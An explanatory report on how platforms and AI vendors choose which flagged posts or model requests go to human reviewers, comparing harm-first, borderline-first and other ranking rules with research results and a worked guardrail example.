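# Choosing which detections people review in content moderation and AI guardrails

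## How a detection reaches a human reviewer

Content moderation means finding material that breaks an online service's rules and deciding what to do about it. On a social platform, the material is posts, comments, images and accounts. Companies that run AI models do much the same with the requests people send to a model and the answers it returns. They use guardrails, which are classifiers or rule sets that check requests or answers and can block, allow or flag them.

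Software makes most of these decisions because there is far too much material for people to read. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook's own figures for the spring of 2023: 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or 4 million posts per reviewer per month. The review budget, meaning the number of items people can review in a given time, is too small to cover even the material that looks suspicious, so someone has to choose which detections people review. A detection is an item that an automated system, a user or a customer has flagged as possibly breaking a policy. Which detections should go to a person depends a good deal on what that person's decision can still change, which is easier to see by following an item through the whole process.

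### A post on a social platform

When someone uploads a post, a classifier gives it a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to break a policy. If the score reaches a threshold the platform has set, the system acts without a person. According to Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020), Facebook's software could remove a post outright when a violation was near-certain, and it ranked the less certain cases for review teams.

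How well a threshold works depends partly on whether the classifier's scores are calibrated. In a calibrated classifier, for example, about 80% of items scored 0.8 break the policy. A classifier can rank posts in the right order and still be poorly calibrated. If only half of the posts scored 0.8 are violations, a platform that removes them expecting to be wrong 20% of the time will be wrong 50% of the time. Those mistakes are false positives, which are items the system acts on even though they break no rule. A false negative is a violating item that the system leaves alone. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

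Borderline detections have scores so close to the threshold that a small change would reverse the automatic decision. A detection is uncertain when its score is near 0.5, where a calibrated classifier is least informative about whether the item breaks the policy. The two categories coincide only when the threshold is 0.5, although people often use the terms interchangeably.

Lykouris and Weng, operations researchers at MIT, split the software's task into three decisions: whether the post stays up for now (classification), whether it joins the review queue (admission), and which waiting post a free reviewer gets next (scheduling). They write that platforms commonly handle the first two with a pair of fixed cut-offs, removing everything above the upper one, keeping everything below the lower one, and sending the middle band to people. They object that posts arrive unevenly and reviewers work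 in shifts, so the same band can overload the queue at some hours. At other hours it can send reviewers too few posts while errors outside the band go uncorrected.

The queue itself is more elaborate than the word suggests. Makhijani, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *QUEST*, describe the one at Facebook, where they built a simulator of the review system. Each review task is a "job". A user report creates one, and so does a classifier flag. A report against a whole page can fan out into separate jobs for the posts on it. The software sorts jobs into queues by language, market and suspected violation. When a reviewer comes free, it picks a group of queues, then a queue within the group, then the job that ranks highest under that queue's formula. One formula that the researchers tried for urgent reports was

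p(t) = p_escalate + α · commit(t)

where p_escalate is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the job will escalate and commit(t) grows with the time the job has waited. A larger α means fewer jobs overrun their deadline, at the price of longer waits for the escalated ones. The reviewer then marks the content as benign, passes it to someone else, or takes an enforcement action such as removal.

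Small changes in load can produce long waits. In one simulation by Makhijani and colleagues, reassigning a queue to a different site raised the share of reviewers' available time in use from 96.4% to 99.6%. The average time from a job's arrival to its decision rose from 189 to 1,343 seconds.

That delay matters because people keep seeing a post while it waits for review. If a harmful post would eventually reach 100,000 people and a reviewer removes it after 10,000 have seen it, the review prevents the other 90,000 from seeing it. The simulator replays each post's views over time because the harm done depends on them.

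After the decision comes retraining. Meta, in its account of how it orders content for review (updated in November 2024), says that every reviewer decision goes into training its technology. This closes a loop with an awkward property, which Lykouris and Weng put near the centre of their paper: posts that never enter the queue never get a human label, so the rule for choosing what to review also shapes what the classifier can learn. (The reviewer need not be a person any more. Language models took over roughly half of Meta's human review requests in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which cites the Financial Times.)

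### A request to an AI model

Microsoft sells businesses access to models from OpenAI and other companies through its Azure cloud. According to its data and privacy terms, classifiers check the prompt and the response in real time, and the system filters them at configured thresholds while it is still producing the response. For most requests, nothing further happens after this automatic step.

A slower process, abuse monitoring, runs behind it. According to Microsoft, the system scores each customer's pattern of use by how often harmful content appears, how severe it is, and whether there are signs of intent, such as repeated jailbreak attempts (prompts written to get a model past its safeguards). Flagged prompts and answers may then be sampled for review, which a language model does by default. A Microsoft employee confirms or corrects the classification if the automated verdict falls below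 a confidence threshold in a complex case, or if the automated reviewer is unavailable. If the review confirms abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem. Severe or repeated abuse can lead to suspension.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses a similar system. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) says that its classifiers are Claude models. When one flags something, the system can add instructions that steer the answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the answer. Patterns of violations lead to warnings and account terminations.

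The largest difference from the social platform is timing. By the time a reviewer reads the exchange, the model's answer has usually reached the user and can't be taken back. A reviewer also can't undo a wrong refusal, because the user has already gone without an answer. Review can still change how later requests are handled, through a corrected rule or a retrained classifier, and it can change decisions about the account, which are reversible. Between January and June 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, a little over a tenth of the number of appeals. The overturned bans are useful as known false positives, but they don't give an error rate for bans in general, because the people who appeal are not a random sample of the people banned.

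Operators also have to decide what counts as one item. A post can mostly be judged by itself, but a request that looks innocent alone may look different as one of fifty from the same account. For this reason, Anthropic summarizes individual interactions and then examines the summaries for account-level concerns. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) makes the same point about long tasks, where some serious risks may become visible only across several interactions.

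A vendor may also have no right to look at a customer's content. Microsoft's human reviewers can open only material that the monitoring system has already flagged or that belongs to a suspicious pattern. Customers with sensitive data can apply to be exempt from human review, though Microsoft warns that detection may then be less accurate. OpenAI's staff cannot review the content of eligible customers who use its zero-retention option. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announces a scheme, due to roll out in phases from the autumn of 2026, that keeps the monitoring data in cloud storage under the customer's control. Under this scheme, the customer's own staff do the human review and Anthropic employees do none, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. Microsoft also promises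 not to use customers' prompts to improve its products without their explicit permission, so the retraining loop that Meta runs on every reviewer decision may be missing here.

"Customer-derived detection" has no standard meaning, so vendors and their customers can easily mean different things by it. It could refer to a complaint that a customer files, a hit from a customer's own rules, or anything a vendor's classifier flags in a customer's traffic. The working definition here is a detection that comes from a customer's live traffic or report, rather than from a test set or a red team (people who attack a system on its owner's behalf to find its weak points).

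### What the reviewer's label is for

A reviewer's verdict on an item is a label, and a company can use the same label to decide the case, train the classifier and measure the system. But reviewers' time is limited, and the item most worth labelling is rarely the same for all three purposes. Makhijani and colleagues list dividing staff time between labelling for training and enforcing policy among the ongoing problems of running such a system.

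For deciding cases, a reviewer's label is useful only when it changes the outcome, so confirming a correct removal adds nothing. Review efficiency measures this as the share of reviewed items on which the automatic decision would have been wrong. It doesn't account for how much each error matters, though a wrong decision matters more on a post that will get a million views than on one that will get three.

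Labels used for training are valuable because they improve decisions about future posts. A post with three views may be the better choice for review if it uses a coded phrase that the classifier will misclassify ten thousand times next month. Lykouris and Weng show that an admission rule that considers only the current post undervalues such labels. Their algorithm puts posts that would inform later decisions in a separate priority queue, which holds at most one post at a time so that learning does not take up too much of the reviewers' time.

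OpenAI faced the same choice when it built a classifier for undesired content in its own traffic. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how the team drew a large random batch of production data, masked personal information and scored the batch with its latest model. The team then picked some items for labelling at random, some because they scored above a threshold, and some because their scores were closest to 0.5. It adjusted the mix over time, depending on which categories most needed work.

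For measurement, the two most important quantities are recall, the share of all violating items that the system catches, and prevalence, the share of all items, or of all views, that break the policy. Facebook put the prevalence of hate speech at 0.10% to 0.11% of content views in the third quarter of 2020. Meta has long preferred prevalence as a headline number. Meta's *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook* (2019) explains that people sometimes see harmful content because nobody detected or reported it, and a count of removals misses that content. Meta's *Q3 2022 Integrity and Safety Reports* (2022) also treats prevalence as the best single measure of how safe the platform is.

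To estimate either quantity, someone has to label items that no one flagged. A randomly drawn post is nearly always harmless, so reviewing it usually corrects no decision and does little to improve the classifier. But a reviewer who read only the 500 highest-scoring posts every day for a year would still not know how many violations had scored low.

Measurement also depends on reviewers applying the same standard over time. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram went from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributes the apparent rise to changes in reviewer training and review workflows, which affected how people labelled the samples. If that is right, a good part of the 50% increase came from the change in labelling. Markov and colleagues audited their labellers and found that random audits worked poorly, because when violations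 are rare, a labeller can agree with the auditor almost all the time just by marking items harmless. Instead, for each category, they audited 10 items labelled as undesired and 10 that the model scored above 0.5.

### A worked example and five rules

This report uses a hypothetical guardrail to compare ways of choosing which detections people review. The guardrail handles 1,000,000 requests a day and blocks those that score 0.7 or higher. An attack is a request that tries to get the model to do something the policy forbids.

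| Score | Requests a day | Share that are attacks | Attacks | Automatic action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and above | 1,000 | 95% | 950 | block |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 1,000 | 45% | 450 | allow |
| Below 0.3 | 998,000 | 0.02% | about 200 | allow |

People can review 500 requests a day, which is half the requests in either upper band, or one in 2,000 of all requests. The middle band stands for the borderline detections, though somewhat loosely, because it includes scores such as 0.31, which is not very near 0.7.

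There are about 1,600 attacks a day, so prevalence is 0.16% of requests. OpenAI measured much lower rates for some categories of harmful prompt. The guardrail catches 950 of the attacks, a recall of about 59%. It misses the other 650 (false negatives) and flags 50 requests that aren't attacks (false positives).

Those 50 are 5% of everything the guardrail blocks and 0.005% of everything it handles. The error rates companies report also depend on the denominator. Meta claimed that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter, but the share of its removals that were wrong could be far higher.

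In practice the people running such a guardrail would know only the scores and the request counts. The two columns about attacks are what they would be trying to find out, and they would have 500 reviews a day to do it with, on top of correcting mistakes and improving the classifier. Five rules for spending those reviews recur in research and practice:

- Most harmful first: reviewers start with the items likely to do the most damage, judged by things like severity, reach and the likelihood of a violation.
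- Borderline first: reviewers start with the items whose scores lie nearest the threshold.
- New-looking first: reviewers start with the items that least resemble anything seen before, as ranked by a novelty score.
- By customer impact: reviewers give more of their time to the items on which a wrong decision would cost customers most.
- By known probability: a random draw picks the items, flagged or not, and each has a chance of selection that the company fixes in advance and records.

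## The case for reviewing the most harmful items first

People who favour this rule judge a review by the harm it prevents. They consider a minute spent on a rude comment that nobody will see again mostly wasted, even if the comment breaks a policy. In making this case, Meta says its reviewers used to spend the vast majority of their time on content that users had reported, which often meant mild violations or posts that clearly broke no rule. Meta now decides what people review first by how severe the harm could be, how quickly the content is spreading, and how likely it is to break a policy.

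A simple version of the rule multiplies these factors and divides by the time a review takes:

value = probability of violation × severity × expected future views ÷ review time

Here are two invented posts, with severity on a scale from 1 to 10:

| | Fake prize draw | Video that may praise a terrorist attack |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of violation | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Severity | 2 | 10 |
| Expected future views | 10,000 | 40,000 |
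| Review time | 20 seconds | 300 seconds |
| Value per second of review | 900 | 400 |

The prize draw goes first because a reviewer could deal with fifteen posts like it in the five minutes that the video takes. The video scores higher only before the scores are divided by review time (120,000 against 18,000).

The order can change while the posts wait, because only future views count. If the prize draw three hours later has only 2,000 views left, its value drops to 180. The video then goes first if it has more than 18,000 views left.

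The severity numbers are judgements, and they strongly affect the review order. Someone at the company has to decide whether praising a terrorist attack is five or fifty times as bad as a prize scam. At fifty times, the video would have gone first from the start.

### How Facebook ranked its queue

Makhijani and colleagues define review value as the rate of bad experiences a review prevents relative to its cost and effort. In its simple form, review value depends on predicted views, severity and review time, and the aim is to maximize it with a fixed number of reviewer hours. The system has to predict views as of the moment of review, so it can reorder the queue as new information arrives.

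Reviewers have different skills, so a platform can't sort everything into one list and work down it. In the simulator, a reviewer can take a job only if she has the skills for it, such as the right language. Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* (2022) likewise describes routing content to reviewers with the right language and subject expertise. A dangerous post in a language with few reviewers can therefore wait while English-speaking reviewers clear much milder posts.

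Platforms can also choose how strictly to rank one group of queues above another. Makhijani and colleagues simulated a market with 51 queues in three groups, A, B and C, where most of the high-value jobs were in A and C. They compared a strict order of A, then B, then C with a split that gave each free reviewer a 60% chance of a job from A or C and a 40% chance of a job from B. When reviewers were scarce, the strict order produced more review value because nearly all the work went to A. With more reviewers, the split did better because under the strict order the extra hours went to B before anyone reached the valuable jobs in C.

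Another formula was meant to catch posts that were spreading fast:

priority = predicted views × max(1, w₁p₁, w₂p₂, w₃p₃)

Here p₁, p₂ and p₃ are classifiers' estimates of the probability that a post is about civic matters, health or COVID, and the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much extra priority each topic gets. The researchers measured coverage, the share of widely seen posts that people had reviewed. Raising the weights increased coverage of the three topics but reduced overall coverage. A weight of 4 achieved at least half of the possible gain in coverage of the topics, with a modest loss in overall coverage.

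They also used the simulator to choose thresholds. In a case study, whether a post was queued for human review depended on its type, its views so far, and whether its classifier score was below a cut-off. Sending more posts to review reduced the system's error rate on high-severity content. All of these plots use simulated data with the company's real numbers hidden, so they show the direction of each trade-off but not how much harm Facebook prevented.

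### Making scores from different classifiers comparable

Facebook had many classifiers, each for a different kind of violation, and a score of 0.8 from the nudity classifier may not mean the same as 0.8 from the hate speech classifier. *Top K Ranking for Multi-Armed Bandit with Noisy Evaluations* (2021) points out that, in content review, a combined ranking won't reliably put the most harmful content first unless the platform calibrates the classifiers.

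*Bandits for Online Calibration* (Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues, 2022) describes how Meta dealt with this. Meta first gave each type of violation a fixed share of reviewer time, which couldn't adapt when violations shifted. It then moved to a single model that ranked content across all types. This was better overall but less precise on particular violations than the specialised classifiers. The newer system keeps all the classifiers and learns how much weight to give each one.

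Its target is a quantity called integrity value:

integrity value = (predicted future views + constant) × severity

The constant keeps severe content that isn't viral from ranking too low. Without it, a terrorist recruitment post in a group of six people would score close to zero.

To estimate severity, the system divides each classifier's scores into ranges and learns a multiplier for each range from reviewers' verdicts. If posts that the bullying classifier scores highly keep turning out to be harmless, the multiplier for that range falls. The system also adds a margin for uncertainty, which is large when a range has few labels and shrinks as labels come in. A post's estimated severity is the highest figure that any classifier gives it:

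estimated severity = max over classifiers of (multiplier + margin) × score

The margin makes this a bandit algorithm, which has to learn from its own choices because it gets results only for the options it tries. Meta learns a post's true severity only if someone reviews it, so the system has to send reviewers some posts whose severity is uncertain. It updates its estimates every five minutes and gives older labels less weight. When a reviewer is free, it favours the post whose estimated integrity value is changing fastest.

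This design lets staff add a new classifier quickly. After a European football championship final, users posted racist comments about Black players, using emojis that are harmless in other settings. Meta's staff wrote a rule to detect those emojis in posts about football, and the bandit learned from reviewers' verdicts how much weight to give the rule.

Meta tested the system in August 2021, ranking 963,908 jobs with the bandit and 1,184,526 with the older model. With the same number of reviewers, the bandit raised integrity value by 13% (95% confidence interval 0.9% to 25.2%). Avadhanula and colleagues calculate that matching that gain with the older model would have taken about 780,000 more reviewer hours a year.

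This evidence comes from a live platform, but it supports harm-first review less strongly than it may seem to. The interval includes a gain of only about 1%. The test also compared two ways of ranking violating content, so it doesn't show how either compares with other approaches, such as reviewing borderline posts first. And integrity value doesn't count finding out that a post is harmless, so a system could score well while leaving wrongful removals in place.

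### Ranking elsewhere, and what regulators expect

LinkedIn's experience is a closer test of whether ranking helps at all, because the company used to review items in order of arrival. Search Engine Journal's *New AI Framework Powers LinkedIn's Content Moderation* quotes LinkedIn as saying that, under this approach, a sizable portion of what reviewers read broke no rule, and violating posts took longer to find if they arrived behind harmless ones. In 2023 LinkedIn described a new system that estimates how likely each queued post or comment is to break a policy and moves the most likely violations forward.

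LinkedIn said that its average time to catch a violation fell by about 60%, according to Social Media Today, and that its models could decide about 10% of queued content without a person. The 60% is LinkedIn's own figure and may somewhat overstate the improvement, because the average would leave out violations that the model ranks last and nobody ever reads. As LinkedIn described it, the ranking uses only the probability of a violation, so the result doesn't show what weighting by severity or views would add.

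In January 2025 Meta shifted its automated enforcement towards severe violations, so severity now matters before items reach the review queue. If software isn't looking for a mild violation, a reviewer will probably see it only when a user reports it. Meta claims that it wrongly removes less than 0.1% of content, but that figure doesn't measure the harm from this change because it doesn't count violations that stay up.

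The UK communications regulator, Ofcom, treats the order of review as part of a platform's legal compliance. Its *Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026), a consolidated draft that is not yet in force, lists prioritisation as a recommended measure, separate from performance targets and resourcing, for large services and for services with several kinds of risk. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, a provider that implements the recommended measures counts as complying with the duties they relate to. A provider can take a different approach, such as reviewing items in order of arrival, but it has to record what it did and how that meets its duties.

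### What happens when the queue is congested

A ranking determines which post is reviewed next, but the platform also has to decide how many posts to let into the queue. In Lykouris and Weng's model, each post has a type, which software can detect, and a true level of harm, which only a reviewer can determine and which is positive for harmful posts and negative for benign ones. In each period the software schedules one waiting post, and whether reviewers finish it depends on how many are working.

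Let r be the expected loss per period from the better of the two automatic decisions, keeping the post or removing it, and let ℓ be the number of periods in which people will view the post. A post that never gets a review then has an expected loss of r × ℓ. If a reviewer reaches it after d periods, the loss is only about r × d, but the post has meanwhile added to the wait for others. The algorithm, called BACID, admits a post when

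β × r × ℓ ≥ Q

where Q is the number of posts of the same type already waiting and β sets how long a queue the platform will tolerate. When the queue is empty, nearly any post gets in. As it grows, the algorithm admits only posts whose automatic decision is risky enough and whose life is long enough to justify the extra congestion. For scheduling, it picks the type with the longest queue, adjusted for how quickly reviewers can handle that type, and takes the oldest post.

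To see why admission matters, suppose one post arrives every period and reviewers finish one every two periods on average. If the platform admits no posts to the review queue, it incurs the full expected loss from every one. If it admits them all, the queue grows without limit, and reviewers eventually judge posts that people have stopped viewing.

Lykouris and Weng measure an algorithm by its regret, which is its average loss above that of an idealised benchmark with limited reviewer capacity. In the example, regret under both extreme policies grows in proportion to the lifetime of posts. BACID's regret grows at most with the square root of the longest lifetime, if the number of types stays fixed. If posts lived 100 times as long, the bound would be about 10 times as high. They also prove that no deterministic stationary policy can improve on square-root growth in every setting. These results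 assume that reviewers never make mistakes and that a post does the same amount of harm in each period of its life. The second assumption fits viral posts poorly, and those posts are a large part of the reason for ranking by harm.

This version of BACID also requires the platform to know in advance how harmful each type of post tends to be, but in practice the platform has to learn this from reviewers' verdicts. Lykouris and Weng give an example with two types of post. Half of the text posts are harmful, and the software already has this figure. Videos are harmful 95% of the time, but the software has no data on them. Videos also have a lifetime only 1/96 as long as that of text posts. The text queue is always longer, so the scheduling rule almost certainly never selects a video for review. Without labels, the software's estimate of a video's harm stays at zero, so it keeps every video on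 the platform.

The version of the algorithm that fails here already includes a margin for uncertainty. Lykouris and Weng write that Meta's bandit relies on a similar kind of optimism. The margin raises the estimated value of admitting videos, but it doesn't get them reviewed ahead of the text posts. Their fix is the separate priority queue for informative posts, which guarantees that some labels arrive whatever else is waiting. The bound on regret then has an extra term for the loss incurred while learning, which shrinks the longer the system runs.

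*Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (2026) argues for moving further away from decisions about single items. It treats moderation as a feedback problem for the whole platform, with several kinds of intervention and competing goals. In simulations of two scenarios, this approach had the lowest overall losses and helped the platform recover much better from a sudden shock. It is an open question whether these results would hold on a live platform.

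### Applying the rule to an AI model's users

The formula needs some changes before it can rank requests to an AI model. A harmful answer usually reaches one person, so there are no future views to predict. Severity still applies, and the nearest substitute for views is what the same account may do next. An account's first request that touches on nerve agents may be a student's question, but a fifth in a week, reworded after each of four refusals, deserves review much sooner. Microsoft's abuse monitoring already combines severity with frequency and signs of intent.

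OpenAI does something similar for threats of violence. It sends conversations of users who are planning to harm others to specialised pipelines, where a small trained team reviews them, according to a company blog post quoted by CP24 (2026).

In one case, OpenAI's review found a dangerous user, but the decision that followed is still disputed. In June 2025 the company's abuse detection flagged a ChatGPT account for "furtherance of violent activities", according to Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). OpenAI considered alerting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, decided the activity did not meet its threshold for a referral, and banned the account. On 10 February 2026 the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, six of them at a school, according to Q107's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months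 before tragedy*. Police said about 25 others were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

OpenAI said it had seen no "credible and imminent" plan for serious physical harm, its test for a referral, according to eWEEK's *OpenAI Discovers Mass Shooter's Secret ChatGPT Account*. Its staff seem to have disagreed about this. CGTN (2026) relays reporting that employees debated whether to tell the police. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a law firm's critical account that cites the Wall Street Journal, says that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity, some wanted to contact the police, and the company's leadership decided against it.

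After the attack, OpenAI told the Canadian government that it was changing its thresholds so that a similar case would lead to a referral. eWEEK also reports that the attacker opened a second ChatGPT account after the ban, and that OpenAI did not detect the account until police had named the suspect. Second accounts are a serious problem for any ranking that relies on repeated behaviour, because a new account starts with no history.

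Better ranking would not have changed the decision in June 2025, since people had already looked at the account. The dispute is about what they should have done next, and the outcome alone can't settle it. We would need to know how many people whose accounts looked equally alarming at the time went on to do no harm, because a lower threshold would mean reporting them to the police too.

### Does the rule only confirm what the classifier already knows?

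In the worked example, the guardrail has already blocked the requests with the highest scores. If the company uses all 500 of its daily reviews on them, reviewers will uphold about 475 blocks and correct 25 false positives, a review efficiency of 5%. They won't find any of the 650 attacks that the guardrail missed. Nearly all of the new labels will confirm the classifier's prediction that requests scoring above 0.7 were attacks.

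I think that's a sound objection to ranking by score, but it has less force against ranking by the harm a review prevents.

The formula at the start of this section works when a post stays up until a reviewer removes it. For a request that software has already blocked, the relevant probability is that the block was wrong. The quantity r in Lykouris and Weng's model accounts for this. If wrongly blocking a request and wrongly allowing one do equal harm, a blocked request with a 95% chance of being an attack counts for only 0.05, the chance that it was blocked wrongly.

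With that correction, reviewers may prioritise requests that the classifier scored low because the possible harm is severe. Suppose the guardrail has allowed a request that has a 2% chance of being an attempt to make a biological weapon, and the company rates such an attempt as 1,000 times as bad as an ordinary attack. If an ordinary attack counts as 1, the request has an expected harm of 20, compared with 0.45 for an allowed request that has a 45% chance of being an ordinary attack.

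Confirming a detection is also valuable when the system can't act without a person. In the setting that Avadhanula and colleagues describe, flagged content that isn't clear enough for automatic removal stays up unless a reviewer agrees with the classifier. The same goes for most of LinkedIn's queue, where the models could handle only about a tenth of the content automatically. If the hypothetical guardrail needed a person's approval to block a request, each of those 475 confirmations would stop an attack.

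Even when a guardrail blocks requests automatically, the company may want a person to approve a suspension or a report to the police. A reviewer who confirms ten blocked attacks from one account has grounds to suspend it, and the suspension could prevent an eleventh attempt whose new wording would have scored below 0.7.

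## The case for reviewing borderline items first

People who favour this rule send reviewers to the items where the automatic decision is most likely to be wrong. In the worked example, 500 reviews of the highest-scoring requests corrected 25 wrongful blocks, a review efficiency of 5%. If reviewers instead take 500 at random from the 1,000 requests that score between 0.3 and 0.7, they will find about 225 attacks that the guardrail allowed, which raises review efficiency to 45%.

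Those 225 corrections come too late to stop the model's answers, but each one gives the company a reason to look more closely at an account and an example of an attack that its classifier scored too low.

Researchers call this approach uncertainty sampling. A common way to rank items is

uncertainty = p × (1 − p)

where p is the classifier's estimate of the probability that an item breaks the policy. The product is largest when p is 0.5, where it equals 0.25. It falls to 0.09 at 0.1 or 0.9, and to zero when the classifier gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

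### Near 0.5 or near the threshold

This formula ignores the threshold, which matters for a guardrail that blocks at 0.7. Here are four requests, assuming that the scores are calibrated:

| Score | Automatic action | p(1 − p) | Chance the action is wrong | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | allow | 0.21 | 31% | 0.31 |
| 0.50 | allow | 0.25 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 0.69 | allow | 0.21 | 69% | 0.69 |
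| 0.71 | block | 0.21 | 29% | 0.68 |

Ranking by p(1 − p) puts the request scored 0.50 first, although the guardrail is much more likely to be wrong about the one scored 0.69. It also gives requests scored 0.31 and 0.69 the same priority.

The last column reflects that a company choosing 0.7 presumably considers a wrongful block worse than a missed attack. If it chose the threshold to minimise expected harm, blocking and allowing must have the same expected harm at exactly 0.7, so 0.7 times the harm of a miss equals 0.3 times the harm of a wrongful block. A wrongful block is then about 2.3 times as harmful as a miss. With the harm of a miss set to 1, the expected harm of leaving the decision to the software is highest at the threshold and falls on both sides. Lykouris and Weng call this expected harm r.

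A company with a threshold of 0.7 should therefore rank requests by closeness to 0.7 if it wants to correct the decisions with the highest expected loss. Distance is only an approximation, because expected loss falls faster above the threshold than below it. The decision on a request at 0.50 has about the same expected loss as the decision on one at 0.79, so reviewers should go further below the threshold than above it.

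The figure of 225 corrections is for a random draw from the middle band. If reviewers instead checked the 500 requests in that band with scores closest to 0.7, and 60% of those were attacks, they would correct 300 decisions.

### Why a score lands in the middle

A score near 0.5 can reflect data uncertainty or model uncertainty, which Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021) distinguish in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*. Data uncertainty comes from the people who supply the labels, who may understand a comment or a guideline differently. More training data won't make them agree. Model uncertainty comes from having too few similar examples in training, for instance when a comment uses new slang or an unusual misspelling, and can be reduced with more labels.

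One way to tell them apart is to train ten copies of a classifier from different random starting points. If all ten give an item 0.5, the uncertainty is probably in the data. If five copies give it 0.05 and five give it 0.95, the average is still 0.5, but the copies disagree because the training data didn't settle the question. The total uncertainty splits exactly into two parts:

P(1 − P) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p

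Here p is one copy's estimate and P is the average over all ten. When the copies all estimate 0.5, the two parts are 0.25 and 0. When they split evenly between 0.05 and 0.95, the parts are about 0.05 and 0.20. The classifier is likely to learn much more from a new label in the second case, although P(1 − P) is 0.25 in both.

### Testing the rule with a simulated moderator

Kivlichan and colleagues at Google Research and Jigsaw compared ranking comments by uncertainty with ranking them by toxicity score. They trained classifiers on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages and applied them to comments from about 50 English-language news sites. They describe the news set as a million comments, but they give a total of almost two million when counting the toxic ones. About 2.5% of the news comments were toxic.

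They changed the setting deliberately, because a classifier in real use has to score comments with topics and expressions that its training data lacked. AUROC measures a classifier's performance as the chance that it scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect classifier 1. The basic classifier's AUROC was 0.97 on Wikipedia comments and 0.78 on news comments.

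In the experiment, a simulated moderator reviewed between 0.1% and 20% of the comments and always gave the correct label. The classifier's own decision stood for all the others. The accuracy of the combined system follows a simple identity:

accuracy with review = model accuracy + review fraction × review efficiency

A comment gets the right label if the classifier was right, or if the classifier was wrong and the moderator saw the comment. The last term is the share of all comments in the second group.

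When violations are rare, accuracy is a poor measure of what review achieves. The hypothetical guardrail makes 700 errors in a million decisions, so its accuracy without review is 99.93%. With a review fraction of 0.05% and an efficiency of 45% for borderline review, reviewers correct nearly a third of the errors, but accuracy rises only to about 99.95%.

Partly for this reason, Kivlichan and colleagues prefer AUROC and AUPRC. Precision is the share of flagged comments that are toxic. AUPRC summarises how much precision the system keeps as its threshold drops and it catches more toxic comments, so it reflects performance on these rare comments more than accuracy does. The researchers calculated both measures for the combined system, including the moderator's corrections.

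Ranking by uncertainty raised review efficiency by more than 30 percentage points, AUROC by about 0.01 and AUPRC by about 0.05. On the Wikipedia comments, ranking by uncertainty instead of toxicity improved AUROC more than any change to the classifier did, at every review fraction measured. This is a fairly strong practical argument for reviewing uncertain items first, because reordering a queue takes much less work than building a better model.

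Reviewing borderline comments first wasn't more efficient at every budget. On news comments, ranking by toxicity became more efficient once the moderator reviewed about 2% of the total. The researchers think this is because the classifiers' false positive rate was higher than their false negative rate, so a moderator who works far enough down the toxicity ranking reaches many comments that were wrongly flagged. With a different training method, which gives less weight to easy examples, the two rankings converged at about 2% and never crossed. For Wikipedia comments, the paper is inconsistent about where the crossover falls.

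The identity above implies that the more efficient ranking also produces higher accuracy for a given classifier and budget. Ranking by uncertainty gave the higher AUROC even at large review fractions, because AUROC is calculated across every possible threshold.

These results are weaker evidence about the harm-first rule than about ranking by score. The simulation counted comments with very high toxicity scores as already handled, so reviewing them usually gained nothing. For platforms where only a person can remove a comment, Kivlichan and colleagues suggest trying a mix of high-toxicity and high-uncertainty comments. Their comparison also gives every error the same weight, regardless of its severity or audience.

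### How much review is worthwhile

Kivlichan and colleagues fixed the review budget in advance. *Efficient, Uncertainty-based Moderation of Neural Networks Text Classifiers* (Andersen and Maalej, 2022) instead gives a rule for when to stop reviewing. On a plot of accuracy against the share of items reviewed, random review gives a straight line, and reviewing the most uncertain items first gives a curve that rises steeply and then flattens. Andersen and Maalej stop where the curve is furthest above the line, because past that point the next uncertain item is less likely to be misclassified than an item picked at random from the full set.

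The scores here are F1, which combines precision and recall, in a version that equals plain accuracy when every item gets exactly one label. On Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity, DistilBERT, a small language model, went from 94.1% to 99.37% with 23.9% of the comments reviewed. A simpler network went from 90.6% to 98.10% with 31.6% reviewed. Reviewing borderline comments first reduced the review work needed to reach the same scores by up to 73.3% compared with random review.

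In the DistilBERT test, reviewing 23.9% of the comments produced a gain of about 5.3 points, so 22% of the reviews corrected an error (5.3 / 23.9). If the comments had been chosen at random, about 6% of the reviews would have done so.

More elaborate ways of estimating uncertainty made little difference. With DistilBERT's ordinary scores, review stopped after 24.5% of comments, and the F1 score was 99.36%. A company could probably try the rule with its existing classifier.

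Sending 23.9% of requests to people would mean 239,000 reviews a day for the hypothetical guardrail, far more than its budget of 500. Andersen and Maalej acknowledge that even a small share of a very large stream can be an enormous workload. They also assume, as Kivlichan and colleagues do, that moderators never make mistakes.

### Do the scores of current guard models pick out their errors?

Many guardrails now use a language model that answers "safe" or "unsafe", with the probability the model gives each word used as a score. These guard models are often better classifiers than the ones in the older experiments, but their scores tend to be close to 0 or 1.

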